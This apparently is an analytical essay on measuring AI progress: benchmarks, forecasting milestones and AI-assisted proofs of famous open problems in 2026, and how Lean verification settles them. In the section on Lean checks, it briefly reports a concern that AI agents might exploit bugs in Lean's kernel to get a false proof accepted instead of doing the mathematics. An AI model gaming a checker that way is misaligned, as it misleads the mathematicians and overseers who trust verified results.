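His colleague Tom Adamczewski argued that better tests become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so spending on them can grow too. If every other benchmark were saturated, he reasoned, the one that wasn't would be extremely valuable. He prefers tests whose difficulty can be increased almost without limit. In his own test, MirrorCode, an AI has to recreate a program without seeing its code, by reading the documentation and observing how the program behaves. The programs could in principle range from ten lines to tens of millions. Even so, models had solved many of the early tasks before he released it, including one based on a program of about 16,000 lines that he guessed would take an engineer several weeks.

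Epoch AI also argues that the only obsolete tests are text problems that are easy to mark and that experts can solve in a few hours. Test developers can drop any one of those features. For example, when Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked which step in the manual first used each one, the best models scored around 40%. Developers could also use longer tasks, work that people have to judge, or problems beyond human experts, such as unsolved mathematics.

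These replies are convincing that people will still be able to find things AI can't do, but less reassuring that trends can still be measured. Burnham is right that a benchmark can be useful even if models score 100% on the day of its release, because it tells people what AI can already do. But such a benchmark can't show whether the next model is better. Researchers also have to combine a series of short-lived tests into one scale before they can extend a trend line through the results.

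Epoch's Capabilities Index tracks progress by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that this works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. A general ability may explain this pattern, or companies may work on many subjects before each release. In the second case, a rising index is weak evidence of progress in subjects that companies have ignored.

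### Tasks without a benchmark

Benchmarks are concentrated in mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easiest to mark. METR tried to widen its coverage in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on longer tasks, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

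Adamczewski admitted on the podcast that benchmarks had misled him. If someone had told him in 2020 how well AI would do on GPQA, he would have predicted a much bigger effect on the economy. Burnham thinks a high score supports only the conclusion that a model can do other tasks like those on the test. This rule is sound, but it doesn't specify how similar the tasks have to be.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 covered some of what was missing. In January she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. By the time Planned Obsolescence published her review in August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned full marks at the olympiad. She couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party, because it seemed to have all the necessary skills but she knew of no case where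 it had done so. It was clearly nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks like that are also easier for AI.

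## Open mathematical problems as milestones

To grade an AI's answers, a benchmark has to use problems that someone has already solved, which limits how hard the problems can be. FrontierMath was among the hardest benchmarks, and AI now scores 94% on it. Unsolved mathematical problems don't have this limit, and in 2026 AI systems solved enough of them to show that such problems work well as milestones.

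Open mathematical problems are good milestones for forecasters in most respects. Their wording is fixed, they have a long record of failed attempts, and their answers can't be in an AI's training data because nobody knows them. The best-known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey expected that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

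A computer can also check the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing precise mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. The proof's author first writes the theorem's statement as code, then writes more code that derives the statement from a few axioms using fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, so nobody has to trust the author or even follow the argument. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts have vetted. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, but AI systems can now do it.

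*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, so the test for a proof exists as code before anyone has found one. Few forecasting questions have had resolution criteria this exact.

### What AI solved in 2026

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 she counted 13, all with AI. She relied on Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, which didn't yet include three of the 13, but a few borderline cases wouldn't change the overall pattern.

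| Date in 2026 | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| July | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Disproved the Jacobian conjecture, in algebra |
| August | OpenAI | Solved ten open problems |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Released 377 results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists |
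| 20 November | Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Proved VP ≠ VNP |

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and most mathematicians believed him. According to *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026*, a general-purpose model disproved the conjecture without human help, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then refined the result.

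The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that does. It is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Its centre shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

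The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It places all of the function's important zeros on a single line. In terms of primes, this means that

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\,x^{\theta}\log x \quad \text{with } \theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, and $C$ is a constant. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the formula hold for some $\theta$ below 1. Mathematicians had not proved even that before OpenAI did in October. Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later.

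VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, whose formula looks almost the same as the determinant's. Computers can work out determinants quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for a permanent grows faster than any polynomial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies' proofs come with Lean versions.

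A list like this could exaggerate progress if AI companies tried hundreds of famous problems and announced only the ones that turned out to be easy for AI. OpenAI did try every open Millennium problem in September before concentrating on one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky accepted that this was a reasonable worry about the earlier results. He thought it didn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because that was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He also wrote that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before it was found.

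An earlier failed attempt is also documented. Anthropic had asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but it produced only a smaller result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Alpöge announced the proof three months later.

### What "checked in Lean" settles

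Eight days before that announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that a Lean proof is convincing only once people have answered four questions about it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the real problem. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement without an error, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove this version, so a more dangerous mistake is a statement that is slightly easier to prove than the real one.

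For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers answered all four questions within about a day. The table follows the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
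| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The last question had become more pressing over the summer. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI would exploit such a flaw instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that, if standard set theory is consistent, the checker's design can't accept a false theorem.

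Claude helped to write both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it, so an independent check matters. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran an independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the result depends on, and it found no errors. Probably few, if any, milestones have a better-tested resolution.

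OpenAI's October release is much harder to tally, because anyone counting the open problems AI solved would have to go through the papers one at a time. Buzzard counted 722 papers, of which 290 had Lean code that he could compare with a main theorem. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Three of the papers without Lean code were withdrawn by their authors because of a sign error.

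### Half a problem, and a problem with a loophole

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, and 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces it to a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the quantum version of the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI proved the first part, and the second was still open in late November.

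OpenAI gave its proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was a little too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Meanwhile, outsiders had to rely on the committee's judgment. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes the pressure to publish the 1,147-page proof. The committee released all of its remaining material on 25 November.

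A question about whether AI will "solve a Millennium problem" shouldn't resolve "yes" because AI solved half of one, since the Clay Institute set the two parts as a single problem. This hardly matters here, because OpenAI had already solved Navier–Stokes. It does matter for questions about how *many* of the problems AI will solve, where listing the two halves separately could avoid the argument.

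The Navier–Stokes problem has a different flaw. Its official wording lets a solver prove any one of four statements. A and B say that a flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI solved the problem as worded by proving C and D, but the fluid in its proof starts at rest and an outside force pushes it. This left open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved that it can, which Pagel describes as the stronger result.

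It would be unfair to call OpenAI's solution a spurious resolution. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled that it was solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But even an expert drafting a question with $1 million at stake left room for an answer that wasn't quite the one people most wanted.

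The Millennium Prizes are a poor guide to what AI has done. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim one for Navier–Stokes. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof, because its rules were written before AI could produce such proofs. A question about whether AI would *win* a Millennium Prize would therefore still be unresolved in December 2026.

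### How much help is allowed

The claim "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis" could describe an AI working alone or a mathematician with a very good assistant. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge, a number theorist, spent months making repeated attempts with Claude and guiding it. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

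The Navier–Stokes run falls between the two. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove. When about 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

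None of this seems to have required a human idea about fluids, since the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results. The staff's role was closer to managing research than to doing it. They also had a reason for optimism that earlier mathematicians lacked, because they had heard a rumour that someone had just solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, and the agents can't have learned from it which answer to look for, because OpenAI had assigned groups to both possible answers.

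The available evidence suggests the models mattered more than the guidance. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on fluid equations with AI for about a year, and Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of it. By 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations. The same two people guided the work throughout, while the models improved a great deal. But they also had a year to learn what worked, so their guidance may have improved too. A better test would give the same model to people with different amounts of expertise and see who gets a proof.

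Until someone does that, a milestone should specify what people may contribute. The strictest version would let them supply only the statement of the problem. A looser version would also let them choose where to direct effort, but not supply mathematical ideas. The Navier–Stokes result appears to meet the looser version. It is much harder to tell whether the Riemann proof does, because nobody outside the project knows which ideas came from Alpöge.

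### Who had the ideas

Most of the solution to an open problem can already be in a model's training data, even though the complete solution can't be. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The strategy differed sharply from the computer-assisted methods that most of the field was using.

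Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow with a smooth force acting on it, and together the layers produce a singularity. However, the combined force may not be smooth, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. By 2023 they had a singularity for the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to find a series of layers whose total force stays smooth, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done this.

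Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Their work makes the Navier–Stokes result weaker evidence that AI can find a new approach to a problem. It is still good evidence that AI can complete an existing approach, because the people who knew this one best had not yet done so.

The other dispute was about unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, among others, in their research, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from that work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could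 not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

A leak of that kind would not explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of an easier version. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. Still, the dispute weakens one of the main attractions of open problems. When mathematicians do their research inside AI companies' products, a partial solution may enter the training data before it is published in a journal, and outsiders can't check whether this has happened.

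Douglas and colleagues made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission, which they found didn't properly credit the earlier work it rests on. This is unfair to the people who did that work and makes it harder to tell how much of the proof is new.

### A proof nobody has read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. He estimated that a version for people would run past 250,000 pages. No human has read the whole proof. It still meets any reasonable milestone for proving the Riemann hypothesis, because such a milestone doesn't require an explanation and the checks leave very little doubt that the proof is correct.

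The figure of 17 million lines was also out of date within a week. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein's team checked the short edition the next day with six checkers, all of which accepted it. The original was more than 200 times as long as the short edition, so its length is a poor measure of how complicated the underlying argument is.

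Shorter code is still far from an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three companies' AI systems, and his draft of 22 November has 265 pages. In it, he derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. Still, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

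The quasi-Riemann proof was far easier to understand. Human experts had already worked through the argument when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared, 13 days after OpenAI's release. They included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses. It relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Radziwiłł said that most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Mathematicians may therefore have learned more from the October result than they have so far from the more famous one in November.

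### Answers and understanding

Some critics think that a proof without an explanation doesn't solve the problem. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proofs, which are chains of valid steps that a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede call the result an answer rather than a solution. They point out that the Clay Institute wanted a proof of Navier–Stokes because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

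*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* makes the same case about the Riemann hypothesis. In principle, a reader can check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else, which is partly why mathematics differs from other sciences. With a proof of 17 million lines, people have to trust the software that checks it.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that a readable argument can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, for example, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft was written by people for people to read, and within hours readers using AI had reported problems in it.

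The mathematician Cohn (2026) makes a more practical argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He sees an open problem as an invitation to explore a promising direction, and whoever solves it is expected to help everyone else understand the solution. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he considers her proof a gain for everyone, himself included, because it opened up new work. He writes that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". In his experience, AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which tend to be messy and needlessly complicated. Buckmaster would probably agree, since he called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

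These are good arguments about what mathematics is for, and mathematicians were making them long before AI could prove anything. But a proof that doesn't help mathematicians can still be evidence of what an AI system is able to do. Pagel shares many of the critics' worries and still calls the Riemann proof the clearest demonstration yet of how well these models can reason. As she says, nobody could have found it by brute force. Cohn's complaint is also about the ability to explain, which AI has yet to show at the same level. A good milestone for that ability would be an AI-written account of the Riemann proof from which a number theorist could teach a course.

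Understanding how an AI system got a result helps forecasters judge what else AI might do. People could look at how Deep Blue chose its moves and see that the method would be useless outside chess. Experts who read the quasi-Riemann proof could say that it combined known ideas in a surprising way. Nobody can yet say whether the full Riemann proof does the same on a larger scale or contains something new, which makes it harder to predict how AI will do on problems with less earlier work to combine.

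## Does a big result on a known problem with conventional techniques count?

Most celebrated AI results solve *known problems*, tasks that were famous and clearly stated before any AI system attempted them. Critics often respond that the AI used only conventional techniques, so the result shows little. "Conventional" can describe either the methods developers used to build the AI or the methods in its solution.

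### Two meanings of "conventional techniques"

Developers can improve an AI without inventing anything, by training a bigger network of a familiar kind for longer. In a debate about such a case (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though very little of it was new, if one counts standard ingredients such as matrix multiplication.

A solution can also use only methods that mathematicians already had, as OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine.

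A system can be conventional in one sense and not in the other. AlphaGo was built from familiar parts, but in its second game against Lee Sedol it played Move 37, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaFold 2 had a new design, but its output is a list of atom positions, which contains no reasoning that could be conventional or new.

Better results from AI built with familiar techniques are evidence that those techniques can still produce improvements. But if the solutions themselves use only familiar methods, they leave open whether AI can invent new ones.

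### The case for counting it

A capability is something a system can do, so capabilities are growing if this year's systems can do things that last year's couldn't, whether developers used new or conventional techniques. Mature technologies improve mostly through known methods that keep producing gains. Christiano expected the same of AI, which he compared to semiconductors. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he described deep learning as an industry whose growth was fast and increasingly predictable, with fewer and fewer big surprises.

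Using familiar methods can even make a solution more impressive, because people had the same tools and didn't succeed. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a question about points on a flat surface, with ideas from algebraic number theory. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that experts in that subject would probably have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no reason to work on this problem. Most mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it.

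Persistence also helped. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can try all the known methods and also pursue less promising approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw something similar in a less famous case. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports his comment that everyone who had worked on the problem started with much the same moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this problem.

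Refusing to count such results would also disqualify a lot of human work. Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, observed in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that plenty of perfectly good mathematics consists of combining existing knowledge and proof techniques.

A big result on a known problem is convincing evidence that AI has become more capable at that task, even if it used conventional techniques. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from spending more, or whether AI will also improve at other tasks.

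### The case against

Famous problems attract money, staff and publicity. Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents that staff moved between problems. A company could reach a famous target this way while its ordinary products hardly improved, in which case the result would be evidence of effort rather than broad ability.

This objection is strong for Deep Blue but weaker for much of the recent mathematics. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes OpenAI's statement that the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The amateur who solved the 60-year-old problem used a chatbot, although an expert had to extract the argument from a poor write-up. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each. If tailored engineering were the main explanation,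 successes should be rare outside the few problems companies targeted.

A general-purpose model can still be much better at some things than others. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract areas such as mathematics and programming. If so, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

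Yudkowsky expects the benefits to spread further. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes improving AI itself. He and Williams could both be right, because people have no quick, reliable way to test whether a wedding is good.

The best way to separate effort from ability would be to give last year's model this year's budget and the same help. Brundage's Atari forecasts show how much the budget can matter, because three of them came true only if one ignored the computing power the winning system used. Companies rarely publish such a comparison for a famous problem.

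### "Innovation" and "industry"

Christiano's side of the 2021 debate suggests another answer, that it depends on how far the result is from the trend and how much effort people had already put into the problem. He and Yudkowsky described part of their disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". An innovation is something that a few people can find and turn into a prototype, such as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. In an industry, many people spend a lot of money improving a product that already matters. Christiano thought that innovations could jump ahead but usually began too crude to affect the world much, and that by the time they mattered, they had become industries, which improve more steadily.

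He gave his reasons in a follow-up discussion with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and bigger rewards attract more people to do it. The more people have already searched an area, the less likely a small idea is to produce a big improvement. He thought AlphaGo could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in Go programs.

A sudden jump in progress is stronger evidence when many people were already working on the problem. Suppose two fields each jump ten years ahead of trend. If only a few part-time programmers had been working on the first, the jump may just mean that a rich company finally tried. If thousands of engineers had been working on the second, they would already have found most of the easy improvements, so the jump there is a much better sign that AI methods have become more powerful.

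One of Yudkowsky's objections was that people who like smooth graphs can pick industries, and measures of them, that happen to be smooth. He considered world economic output the least handpicked example, but thought it was smooth because it adds up so many things that a leap in one barely moves the total.

He also denied that having most of the technology gives you a proportional share of the results. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. AlphaGo had many technical predecessors, but playing strength didn't rise smoothly from one to the next. Extra people don't always help either, since in his view a core research team often works poorly once it has more than about 50 people.

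Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, added that physics doesn't make high-impact inventions harder to develop. If nuclear weapons had been easy enough to make, someone might have developed one alone, much as Andrew Wiles worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if sudden, large effects are rare in many other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He started from about a 5% chance of such an effect from AI and saw no particular detail that should change that estimate much.

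Shah's approach is a sensible starting point, but Bensinger is right that facts about a particular technology can quickly outweigh it. For judging a milestone, Christiano's rule has the advantage that people can at least estimate past effort.

For a famous mathematical problem, we need two such estimates, one for mathematicians and one for AI companies. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, which is good evidence that it was hard. AI companies had been trying for a very short time, so they could still make large gains just by spending more. The proof is strong evidence of how capable AI has become, but much weaker evidence that AI abilities generally arrive in leaps.

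### The rival hypothesis

People who disagree about whether a result counts are often comparing growth with different alternatives. Suppose that capabilities are growing broadly, with help from new ideas, and that this gives AI a 20% chance of being able to solve a certain famous problem this year. The table compares this view with three rivals, using made-up probabilities for a solution whose techniques are conventional in both senses.

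| Rival view | Chance of the result under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Belief in broad growth, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods are exhausted | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| No new ideas are being found | 18% | 1.1 | 53% |
| AI improves only where computers can check its answers | 20% | 1 | 50% |

If existing methods were exhausted, more computing power and training would no longer give AI new abilities, so a big new result from those methods would be very surprising. Such a result would hardly be surprising if AI systems could only combine what people already know, or if researchers had merely stopped finding new ideas, because old ideas can keep producing results for years.

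A result with nothing new in it may therefore not be evidence of invention, but it doesn't show that progress is stalling. An unfamiliar method in the solution would change the second row a lot. If the chance of seeing one were 2% without new ideas and still 20% under broad growth, the ratio would be 10.

The third row lists the possibility that Williams raised. No mathematical proof can count against it, however hard the problem, so testing it requires results other than proofs.

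### Choosing the problem afterwards

These ratios apply only to a problem that someone named beforehand, not to whichever one AI happens to have just solved. Suppose there are 20 famous problems, and that each independently has a 5% chance of being solved this year even if AI progress has stalled. The chance that at least one is solved is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If capabilities are growing, suppose the chance is 30% for each problem.

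| Observation | If stalling | If growing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one problem named beforehand | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| AI solves at least one of the 20 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| AI solves at least six of the 20 | 0.03% | 58% | about 1,800 |

A single famous problem solved by AI is therefore weak evidence, while many solved problems together can be overwhelming evidence. The last figure is far too high for real cases, though, because one new model or method of proof may solve several problems at once.

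The number of candidates can also be much larger than 20. Quanta Magazine notes that Erdős posed thousands of questions and that many of AI's mathematical successes have been answers to them. If AI had a 0.5% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions while its capabilities were stalled, it would still solve about five. The unit distance result deserves more weight than a solution to a typical Erdős problem because the unit distance problem was already famous.

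Researchers may also set out to solve one problem and publish a result on another. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but its attempt raised the share of the zeta function's important zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended byproduct. It was a real advance, but judging the pace of progress from it would require knowing how many other requests produced nothing.

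The selection problem largely doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, as Yudkowsky argued. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast date on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Five remained after Navier–Stokes, so that is about 2% for each if they were independent and equally likely.

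### What language models do well in mathematics

In August 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* to try to work out what the successes had in common. He noticed that the most famous ones were nearly all examples or counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, while proving the claim requires covering every case.

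He didn't think language models had a special talent for existence claims. Logically, many theorems can take that form. Vinogradov's theorem, for example, states that there is a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. But nobody would call it an existence claim, because the hard part is finding the primes, not the starting number. Almost any proof also requires mathematicians to find things along the way, such as a property that links what they know to what they want to show.

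Gowers thought two obvious strengths of language models explained this. They know a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. They should therefore do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none especially new, until one works. Experts' reactions gave this view some support. The experts were often amazed at first, then realised that a suitable specialist could have found the solution quite easily with a small hint.

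He listed eight ways to look for an example and expected models to be good at four of them:

- trying standard examples
- building an example piece by piece
- choosing one at random
- choosing a "generic" one, when almost every candidate works.

Three of the others depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress: leaving the details of the example open until the proof determines them, trying to prove the opposite and seeing where the attempt fails, and repeatedly repairing a wrong guess. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". It lets mathematicians abandon most approaches early, which matters when there are too many for even a computer to try.

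In his experience, the models didn't have this skill yet. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but five such reductions led to no progress. He thought the skill might not develop by itself, because published proofs leave out the dead ends, giving models few examples to learn from, and because a fast system has less need to avoid them. He suggested penalising models for dead ends during training, but expected AI to catch up anyway, probably quite soon.

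Gowers also said he would be confident that AI had cleared this hurdle if it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is, in effect, to find how many cards can be on the table in a generalised version of the card game Set before a valid set must appear. The solution was far better than all previous results, used a method Gowers had never considered, and prompted a burst of further work.

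### Old ideas and new ones

The pattern of counterexamples that Gowers described ended less than two months later. OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, and proofs of the full Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. All three results show that no counterexample exists.

In August, Schneier and his co-author drew a related distinction that is harder to assess. They thought AI was very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building new theory, though they guessed that this would change "sooner rather than later". The quasi-Riemann proof fits their description, but the full Riemann proof might not.

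In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, a solution that combined existing techniques from separate areas in a new way could always have counted.

Zador, a neuroscientist, reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, both the highest figures among the five. This supports the idea that AI draws on unusually wide knowledge. But Zador compared it with only three human proofs and assigned steps to fields automatically, from the names of files and results.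 A proof with millions of lines also has more opportunities to draw on different fields.

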